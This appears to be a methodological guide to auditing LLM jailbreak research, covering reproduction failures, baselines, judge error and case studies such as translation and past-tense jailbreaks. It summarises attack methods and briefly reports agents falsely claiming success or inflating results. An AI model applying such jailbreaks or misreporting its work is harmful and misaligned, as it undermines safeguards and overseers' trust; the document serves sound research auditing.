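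The researchers compared the behaviour of some original and rebuilt programs as well as their scores. For one attack, which rewords a request in the past tense and tries again up to 20 times, both versions succeeded on the same two of three test requests and failed on the third. The researchers also compared the code of four rebuilt attacks with the originals, and all four passed this audit. One of them, ReNeLLM, used a fixed temperature where the original varied it, and its ASR was 13.5 points above the published figure. Passing the audit therefore didn't guarantee a matching ASR, though it is unknown whether the temperature caused the difference.

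An exact match confirms only what the paper measured, including any mistakes by the judge. It doesn't supply a missing no-attack baseline. Someone could reproduce CatAttack's combined error rate exactly and still not know how often the model fails in three runs without the attack. A match is good evidence that the published rate wasn't a typing error or a lucky run. If the responses are really harmful, it also supports the claim that the attack can work. It adds very little to a causal claim that lacked a proper comparison.

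### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A failed reproduction can be harder to interpret. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when its prompt mentions subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. This requires no attacker, but the claim has the same form as an attack claim: a particular change to the prompt causes a harmful outcome.

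CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks. The system prompt described the model as a coding assistant, and the researchers added one of 121 endings to it, such as one saying that the code was for an organisation based in Tibet. They sent each combination five times and had a language model score the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). When the prompt contained no sensitive words, 19% of the responses were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43% and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

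Each ending got 250 responses. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses, the sampling error on the 8.2-point difference is about seven points either way. With 120 endings compared to the baseline, about six would differ from it significantly by chance alone. But CrowdStrike reports significant increases for Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and chance results would be unlikely to cluster on such closely related subjects.

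In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh describe four ways they tried to find the effect.

The researchers first imitated the original experiment, using two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, with 20 tasks and five responses to each. A language model again scored the code from 1 to 5. In a second version, the judge instead answered a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw. The third experiment tested whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general. The model solved the problems normally and started refusing only when the prompt linked the fictional employer to a "terrorist group". Finally, the researchers ran the two triggers and a control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of coding tests from Meta and CrowdStrike. This test didn't depend on a language model's judgement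 because it used static analysis, in which a program checks the code for known kinds of flaws.

None of the three security tests showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. Kroiz and Singh say their approach may be the reason. They have no background in security, which made it hard to write good instructions for a judge, and CrowdStrike's post leaves out many details of the experiment. It lists the prompt endings but gives neither the full set of tasks nor the judge's instructions. It also doesn't explain how refusals affect the vulnerability rate, although R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong.

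The tests were also rather small for an effect of this size. If the true rates are 19% and 27.2% and the responses are independent, an experiment with 100 responses per condition, like Kroiz and Singh's first one, would find a statistically significant difference only a little more than a quarter of the time. With 282 per condition, it would find one about 64% of the time. To have an 80% chance, they would have needed roughly 410 per condition.

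The most revealing difference is in the baselines. In one of Kroiz and Singh's experiments, about 85% of the responses were vulnerable without any political context in the prompt, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. A commenter suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the judge was flagging secure code, but agreed that the code was insecure after reading some of the responses. The tasks may have differed between the two experiments, or the judges may have used different standards for what counts as vulnerable. At a baseline of 85%, a relative increase of 43% is impossible because it would take the rate above 100%.

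The discussion under the post contains no reply from CrowdStrike. The failed attempt is a good reason not to rely on the original finding yet, but doesn't refute it. CrowdStrike could make a much better test possible by publishing its tasks, its judge's instructions, and the responses for Tibet and the baseline.

### The Scots Gaelic jailbreak

A reproduction can produce nearly the same response and still undermine the original conclusion, as an older case shows. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated all 520 AdvBench requests into Scots Gaelic and sent them to GPT-4. Human readers counted 43.08% of the responses as successes, versus 0.96% for the same requests in English. When an attacker could choose the best of four languages with little text online, the rate was 79.04%.

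Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one of the paper's examples, a request for bomb-making instructions. The paper had printed only the beginning of GPT-4's response. Souly and colleagues generated three responses using the same version of GPT-4, temperature and translation service. Members of the same team later recalled, in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), that the attempt looked successful at first because the response began much like the published one. When they read the rest, they found that it told the reader to plan the device, gather materials, build it and test it, but gave no information that would help anyone do so.

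The two groups mainly disagreed about what counts as success. Yong and colleagues counted a response if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, and they put nonsense in a separate category. By that rule, the vague bomb instructions would probably count. Souly and colleagues asked whether the response was useful to an attacker. The original paper's abstract says that GPT-4 "provides actionable items" in 79% of cases, which is a stronger claim than the labelling rule can support.

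The re-test covered one request, so it can't show what the rate would have been if Yong and colleagues had required useful answers. The original comparison with English also still largely holds. GPT-4 engaged with harmful requests much more often when they were translated, even if some of its answers were worthless.

Souly and colleagues then looked for a general explanation and found that many jailbreaks make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. The same jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals, such as string matching, will miss this loss of quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching rated responses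 an average of 0.48 higher than human readers did.

Translation is also hard to hold constant, because online translation services change. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that attacks over several turns produced harmful responses 59.84% of the time with automatic translation and 75.82% with human testers. Success with automatic translation correlated strongly with translation quality. The human testers may also have been better at steering the conversation, so language may not account for the whole 16-point difference.

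Translation alone seems to do little against some later models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested untranslated and translated requests in ten languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe responses 3% to 8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 1.5% to 6% of the time. Scots Gaelic wasn't among the ten languages, so these figures don't show whether the original attack still works.

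### Five explanations for a failed reproduction

When a reproduction fails, the original result may be wrong, but there are at least four other explanations. Each one predicts something different.

| Explanation | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The gap shrinks towards zero as both sides add runs under the same conditions |
| The model changed | The same saved prompts succeed on the original version and fail on the current one |
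| The reproduction is faulty | The new code departs from something the paper states, and correcting it closes the gap |
| The paper omits a detail | The new code follows everything in the paper, and the gap closes once the authors supply the missing detail |
| The original is wrong | The authors' own code and data don't give the published result on the original model, or their saved responses don't meet their stated criterion |

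Chance is the easiest explanation for a mismatch to assess, because anyone who knows the number of requests can calculate how much two runs of the same experiment are likely to differ. If the gap between the published and reproduced results is well outside that range, more runs won't remove it.

A change of model can make a working attack appear not to work. TAP, an automated attack that refines its prompts, had a published ASR of 94% against GPT-4o, and Fang and colleagues got 86%. Their version scored 0% against GPT-5.1, so somebody who had tested only that model might have concluded that TAP never worked. A high score on a different model can also mislead, since one of the other attacks scored 94% against GPT-5.1 and 0% against GPT-OSS-120B, a model with public weights. If the original version of a model is no longer available, as often happens with commercial models, it may be impossible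 to rule out a model change as the reason for a failed reproduction.

To look for a fault in the reproduction, researchers can send the saved prompts from the original attack through the new setup. If those prompts succeed and the rebuilt ones fail, the model and the judge are probably fine, and the problem lies in how the new code writes its prompts. If both fail, the fault may be in how the program sends messages or scores responses. Distinguishing a programming mistake from a detail that the paper omitted also requires comparing the new code with the paper's text.

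Fang and colleagues had this problem with ISA, the attack with the 16-point shortfall. The repair agent found that the main logic already matched the authors' code. The researchers suspect the shortfall comes from differences in message formatting, maximum response length and how the program packs its prompts. They didn't confirm this, which would mean changing those settings one at a time until the gap closed.

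Showing that the original result is wrong takes the most evidence, and most of it has to come from the original authors' files. A failed reproduction based only on the paper's text isn't enough, because a detail missing from the text could always explain the failure. The agents' version of GTA built from the text alone reached only about half the published ASR, but the version they built with the code matched it exactly.

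A failed reproduction can have more than one cause at once. In the DeepSeek case, chance could have hidden a real effect of 8.2 points, but the gap between baselines of 19% and 85% is far too large to be chance and suggests that the tasks or judges were different. If the baselines in a failed reproduction agree and only the attack rates differ, the cause is probably the attack or how the judge scores its responses. If the baselines disagree, the two teams need to find out why before they can learn much from the difference between their attack rates.

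## How to audit an attack paper step by step

An auditor can find many faults in an attack paper without prompting a model. The procedure below therefore starts with checks that need only the paper and its files, and leaves expensive model runs until the auditor knows what they need to test. Each step is useful even if a later one is impossible, for example because a company has withdrawn the model.

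| Step | What the auditor has afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the artifact's version | A fixed copy that others can check |
| 2. Write out each claim | The estimand and threat model behind each reported number |
| 3. Reconcile the row counts with the paper's tables | Limits on how far missing rows could move the result |
| 4. Compare original and altered inputs | A list of everything the attack changes |
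| 5. Recompute the tables from the logs | Any errors in counting, copying or rounding |
| 6. Run the code unchanged, then with environment repairs, then as the paper describes | The size of any difference caused by a conflict between paper and code |
| 7. Run the same goals without the attack, with an equal budget | The attack's effect |
| 8. Check a sample of verdicts by hand | The judge's error rate in each run |
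| 9. Ask the authors | Missing files and explanations |
| 10. Report | A separate verdict on each claim |

### Freezing the release and opening it safely

Released code keeps changing, so the auditor first records the commit, an identifier for one exact version of a repository. The commit doesn't cover files that the program downloads while it runs, such as datasets, model weights or the judge, so the auditor saves copies of those too. The auditor also records a checksum for each saved file, a short code computed from its contents, so that others can confirm they have the same file. If the code has changed since the paper was published, the auditor also saves the last version from before publication.

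Opening the files needs care because a data file can contain a program. Python's pickle format, which researchers often use for saved results and model weights, can run arbitrary code when the file is loaded. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) used automated tools to scan 1,388 artifacts from four leading security conferences, and the tools flagged possibly unsafe loading of untrusted data in 611 of them. One program loaded a saved file before verifying its checksum, so any malicious code would have run before the check.

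Most warnings from such tools are less serious than they look. The study reviewed 250 of them, five from each of the 50 most widespread types, and found that 138 were false alarms. Of the other 112 (44.8%), only ten involved an unsafe operation that an outsider's input could plausibly reach. But the study considered only attackers who can't change the code, and an auditor who downloads a stranger's code can't assume that its author is honest. A conference's artifact badge doesn't show that the code is safe, because the reviewers only check whether it works.

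As a precaution, auditors usually run the code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards. It should hold no personal files or saved passwords, reach only the internet addresses that the experiment needs, and use an account with a low spending limit for any paid model. Auditors should prefer file formats for model weights that store only numbers. Attacks on agents should target a local copy of the web page or shop, so that a successful attack harms nobody.

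Attack papers carry a risk that most research code doesn't, because their datasets consist of text written to manipulate language models. An auditor who asks an AI assistant to summarise the files exposes it to that text. The assistant should therefore have no access to anything outside the virtual machine, and a person should check its conclusions against the files.

### Claims, row counts and inputs

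The invented paper with 200 prompts shows how the next steps fit together. It reports that the attack succeeded on 164 prompts, or 82%, but the released log has only 160 rows, 120 of them successes. In this example, the attack also puts each request into a fictional story, the attacker can only send prompts to the model, and each prompt gets ten tries.

The auditor writes each claim as a sentence that the evidence could contradict. The existence claim is that the named model gave real harmful help in response to at least one altered prompt. The rate claim is that at least one of ten tries succeeded for 82% of the 200 prompts. The causal claim is that the story makes the model comply with more of these requests than it would if each were asked plainly ten times.

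The reported 82% lies outside the missing-row bounds of 60% and 80%, so it conflicts with the log.

The auditor then compares each original request with its altered version and lists every difference. Suppose every altered prompt contains the story but also asks for the answer as a numbered list, a change the authors don't mention. Until somebody tests the two changes separately, the auditor can't tell how much each contributes to any measured effect.

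### Recomputing the tables from the logs

In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Baek and Pradel (2026) call this step a "last-mile reproduction". It recomputes a table from saved raw data, while a full reproduction generates the data again. Their AI agent, Artisan, writes a script to regenerate a table from a paper's artifact. They tried it on 60 tables from 23 software engineering papers. Although all 23 papers had passed a conference's artifact review, they found 20 inconsistencies between published tables and artifacts, in 13 of the papers.

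Of the 20 inconsistencies, nine arose because the public artifact differed from the one behind the paper, five from copying numbers wrongly, four from rounding and two from errors in the artifact. One table gave 1.15 where the artifact gave 0.15. The researchers reported the 16 inconsistencies that were not rounding errors, and the papers' authors confirmed 14 of them. The study excluded artifacts that depend on commercial models or give different results each time, so a typical jailbreak paper would not have qualified, but anyone can do the same recount on a log of verdicts.

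The recount has to start from the individual verdicts, because a results file saved by the authors would match the paper even if the paper was wrong. Some of the scripts by Artisan's agent copied such a file. Artisan has a second language model that looks for this shortcut. With that model off, 21 of the 60 scripts copied their results, compared with two with it on.

In the invented example, the recount gives 120 successes in 160 rows, and the analysis script has no step that adds or removes any. The 82% must have come from other rows or other verdicts.

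### Three ways of running the code

The auditor runs the attack only at this point, first using the code exactly as released. If that fails, the auditor repairs the environment but not the attack, following the rule from Chen's audit of software exploits. The auditor then runs the attack again, following the paper wherever it conflicts with the code. The difference between the last two results directly measures how much the conflict affects the outcome.

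A program that finishes without an error has not necessarily run the experiment. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents based on five language models install 51 research artifacts on new virtual machines. In 60 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped by itself and reported success. One had successfully tested a toy model but had never installed a library that the paper's experiment needed. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand what will prove that the attack ran, such as a new response file that covers all 160 prompts.

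Fixing the number of runs and the random seeds before seeing any results is just as important, because the auditor may otherwise be tempted to rerun the code until the result matches the paper's. In the ReproBridge study, Wang and colleagues did not let their human reproducers discard a valid run just because its result disagreed with the paper. Their AI agents kept a record of changes, separating repairs needed to run the code from corrections to the experiment and changes made for convenience.

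The human reproducers' five runs gave a range for judging whether another result was compatible. If five runs have mean x̄ and standard deviation s, a sixth should fall within

x̄ ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

about 95% of the time. The 1 under the root allows for variation in the new run, and the 1/5 for uncertainty in the mean of the first five. (Wang and colleagues also made the range extend at least 1% of the mean in each direction.)

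Suppose the auditor's five runs on the 160 released prompts succeed on 117, 119, 120, 122 and 122 of them. The mean is 120, and the expected range for another run is 114 to 126. The log's 120 successes fall within that range, so the released code could easily have produced the log. These runs don't test the 40 prompts that are missing from the log.

### The equal-budget baseline and the hand check

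Suppose the released data includes no run without the attack. The auditor sends each of the 160 plain requests once, and the model complies with 12 of them (7.5%). When the auditor sends each request ten times, as in the attack, the model complies at least once for 72 of them (45%). The attack's success rate is 75%, so its effect is 75 − 45 = 30 percentage points. Subtracting the single-try baseline instead would have given 67.5 points.

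Because both runs use the same requests, the auditor can pair them. Let b be the number of requests on which only the attack succeeded, c the number on which only the baseline did, and n the number of pairs. The standard error of the effect is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

With b = 60, c = 12 and n = 160, the standard error is 4.7 points, so the sampling error is about nine points either way. From the totals alone, 120 and 72, a reader could work out only that the sampling error is between 7 and 13 points.

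The missing rows create a larger uncertainty. At worst, the attack failed on all 40 missing prompts and the baseline would have succeeded on all of them, making the effect over all 200 prompts (120 − 112) ÷ 200, or 4 points. In the opposite case, the effect would be (160 − 72) ÷ 200, or 44 points. These limits don't include sampling error, which would be about ten points at the lower limit, so we can't rule out that the attack has no effect on the full set.

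Even without any responses, the 40 missing requests would help a great deal. The auditor could send each one ten times to complete the baseline. If 18 succeeded, the baseline over all 200 would be 90 successes, or 45%. The attack's rate would still be between 60% and 80%, but its effect would now be between 15 and 35 percentage points.

All these figures depend on the judge. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 responses. The paper chose the language model Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and counted 11.6% of the failures as successes. A judge that only matches phrases counted 64.2% of them as successes. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, so even careful human reading leaves some doubtful cases.

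For the hand check, the auditor draws recorded successes and failures at random from both runs. Ideally, two people read each response next to the original request, without knowing which run it came from. Suppose 38 of 40 sampled successes are real in each run, and the sampled failures contain no missed successes. Then about 5% of the successes in each run are false, and the effect shrinks only from 30 points to 28.5. If instead a fifth of the attack's successes were false and all of the baseline's were real, the effect would fall to 15 points.

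### Finding the cause of a gap

If the auditor's result differs widely from the published one, the cause may be the data, the code, the model, the judge or the attempt budget. The auditor can test these by starting from their own setup and switching one factor at a time to the paper's version, but the results can be misleading when the factors interact.

In another invented case, a paper reports an attack success rate of 82% and the auditor gets 40%. The two experiments differ only in the judge and the budget, so the auditor tests all four combinations of judge and budget.

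| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 40% | 50% |
| Ten tries | 52% | 82% |

If the auditor changes the budget first, the budget adds 12 points and the judge then adds 30. If the auditor changes the judge first, the judge adds 10 and the budget then adds 32. Both orders account for the full 42-point gap, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which factor matters more. The order matters because every extra try gives the lenient judge another chance to pass a bad response. Starting from the auditor's setup, changing each factor alone accounts for only 12 + 10 = 22 points, and the remaining 20 appear only when both change.

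Other fields have the same problem. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on financial forecasts, recommends the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the example above, this gives 22 points to the budget and 20 to the judge. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) works through an investment return in which the interaction was only 0.1 percentage points, so splitting it equally made little difference. With an interaction of 20 points, the averages would hide the most useful finding, so the auditor should publish all four results.

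Testing every combination of n factors takes 2ⁿ runs, as *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) explains, so the five factors here would take 32. An auditor with complete logs can change the judge by scoring the saved responses again, reduce the budget by ignoring the later tries, and shrink the dataset by ignoring some rows. Only changing the code or the model requires new responses, so four sets of runs can cover all 32 combinations.

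This shortcut fails if the attack uses the judge's verdicts to choose its next prompt, because a different judge would have led to different prompts. It also fails if the program stopped at the first recorded success, because a stricter judge might reject that response and there would be no later attempts to score.

If switching to the authors' code closes the gap, the auditor still has to find out which part of the code made the difference. Fang and colleagues warn that small mismatches in prompt structure, control flow or retry logic can substantially lower the attack success rate.

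### Asking the authors and writing the verdict

Authors may take weeks to answer. *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (2024) reports an attempt to recover missing files from published studies. A first reply took an average of 24 days and completing the request another 29, with about three emails each. Of the 40 authors, 30 replied and 21 supplied what the researchers asked for. An auditor should send the questions as soon as the file checks are finished and run the experiments while waiting.

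It is less clear how much authors' help improves a reproduction. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff contacted their authors while re-implementing methods from 50 papers. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and only one of the 24 whose authors did not. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cautions that authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to answer.

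Consulting the authors helped much less in a study of 601 computer systems papers, where the researchers tried to run the original code. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) reports that they succeeded in 32.3% of cases with limited time, 48.3% with ample time, and 54.0% when they could also consult the authors. Released code probably answers many of the questions that Raff had to ask, so the authors are probably most useful to an auditor when files are missing.

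*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* offers a good format for the report. It links each conflict between a paper and its code to the relevant file, at the exact version the researchers read, so a reader can check it in a browser. Where the researchers narrowed or withdrew an allegation after review, a note explains the change. The report also describes how authors can dispute an entry.

For the invented paper, an auditor could defend this verdict:

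The attack can make the model give real harmful help. Two people read 40 of the recorded successes, and 38 contained such help. The reported success rate is 82%, but the released log shows 75% on 160 of the 200 prompts. Even if the attack succeeded on all 40 missing prompts, the overall rate would be only 80%. The authors have not explained why those rows are missing. On the 160 released prompts, the attack succeeded 30 percentage points more often than plain requests given the same ten tries, with a sampling error of about nine points. Over all 200 prompts, the difference could be anywhere from 4 to 44 points, before sampling error. This is the combined effect of the story and the numbered list.

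The verdict includes no accusation that anyone hid failures, and the numbers don't support one. Removing failures from the log would have raised its success rate, but that rate is lower than the published one.

### What authors can release

JailbreakBench's public format for recording jailbreaks contains much of what an auditor needs. For each goal, the record holds the request and its category, the altered prompt, the model's response and the judge's verdict. It also lists the number of queries made, the number needed before the attack succeeded, and the number of tokens in the prompts and responses. A separate description covers the attack's settings and whether the attacker had white-box access, had black-box access or transferred prompts from another model. The standard evaluation turns off random sampling and limits each response to 150 tokens by default.

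With these records, an auditor can recount the successes, compare the prompts and judge the responses again. But the published example has only one prompt and one response per goal, so it gives the number of earlier tries without their prompts or responses. It also has no place for the model's response to the plain request. Authors who use this format should add a row for every try and matching rows for the no-attack baseline.

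An audit should also check what the query counts include. For Vicuna, Chao and colleagues list an average of two queries for a random-search attack and 256,000 for GCG. The smaller figure excludes the queries used to design the attack's prompt template and find a good starting point. That is reasonable if a later attacker can reuse both, but the figure doesn't measure how many queries it took to develop the attack.

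JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to check whether a defence makes a model refuse too much. An auditor can use the harmless requests as negative controls for the judge by sending them through the attack and counting how many answers the judge marks as harmful.

Authors can save auditors further work by writing down how to run the code. In the ReproBridge study, AI agents prepared a package for each paper with repaired code, installation instructions, a script for each experiment and a guide to unclear settings. Other agents then reproduced 90.8% to 94.7% of the selected results, depending on the model, compared with 67.6% to 89.2% when using the original code. Each package cost about $140 in model fees. Authors who prepare a package before submission can also correct any conflicts they find.

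Chao and colleagues defend publishing jailbreak prompts in full. They showed their material to leading AI companies first. They argue that most attack code is already public, that search engines offer most of the same information, and that developers can train models on the prompts. These arguments are weaker for a new attack on a product in daily use, or for responses with dangerous details that are hard to find elsewhere.

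Authors can use gated access for such material. The public release would include the analysis script and a numbered row for every try, with its condition, verdict and settings. The prompts and responses would go only to researchers who identify themselves, explain their purpose and agree not to pass the text on. A public checksum for each withheld text would let those researchers confirm that nobody had changed it since publication. Authors would need to add a secret random string to short texts before computing the checksums, because outsiders could otherwise test guesses against them.

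Gated access works best if a conference or research institute decides who gets in, since authors have an interest in turning away their critics. The public could still recount the results and calculate bounds for missing rows. Approved researchers would check the judge and could publish its error rates without publishing the responses.

### What automated checks leave to people

*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of this work can be automated for security papers. In its toolkit, a language model first estimates from the paper and its instructions whether the code is likely to run. An agent then tries to install and run the code in an isolated environment. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier study in which people spent more than eight years of combined working time checking artifacts by hand.

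The two stages together gave the right answer for 72% of 126 papers. But people had managed to run the code for only 33 of these, so labeling every artifact unrunnable would have been right 74% of the time. The first stage was meant to save effort by rejecting hopeless cases, but it rejected only six of 130 papers, three of them wrongly.

The agent was more useful. In a test on 311 papers, it set up 23 of the 82 artifacts that people had been able to run (28%). It also reported success on 46 artifacts that people had not been able to run. It may have repaired some of these, but its reports of success need checking. During development, it once proposed commenting out an entire program, which would then have run without errors because it did nothing.

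A third part of the toolkit looks for common faults in a paper's method, including an unsuitable threat model. It recognised seven of these faults with an F1 score above 92%, but the dataset had only 30 papers, ten of which the researchers had used to set up the detector. Heye and colleagues leave human experts to decide whether the reproduced results are valid and whether a paper deserves a badge.

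They used small models, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models run research code far better. In the November 2026 ReproBridge study, Claude Opus 5 reproduced 89.2% of the selected results from the original code, although people had already shown that all of them could be reproduced. Agents can also find problems just by reading. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 280 recent papers for which users had reported problems with the code. The best agent found something related to at least one reported problem for 89.7% of the papers, and the exact problem for 59.7%. It was less reliable at spotting code that runs normally but produces a wrong number, which is the fault that matters most for an attack success rate.

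AI auditors also miss errors in other agents' work. Human reviewers found that 39 of 818 results from the ReproBridge agents were invalid. In one case, an agent had measured a time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206, its own projection for the full dataset. One AI auditor missed eight of the 39 invalid results and another missed 15. Both rarely raised false alarms, so they are useful for finding suspicious results, but a result they don't flag may still be invalid.

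When a script's output disagrees with a paper, Baek and Pradel leave it to a human expert to decide whether there is an error and where it lies. When auditing an attack paper, people also have to decide whether a response gives real help with something harmful, whether the tested system is close enough to the one the conclusion is about, and how much of the evidence is safe to publish.
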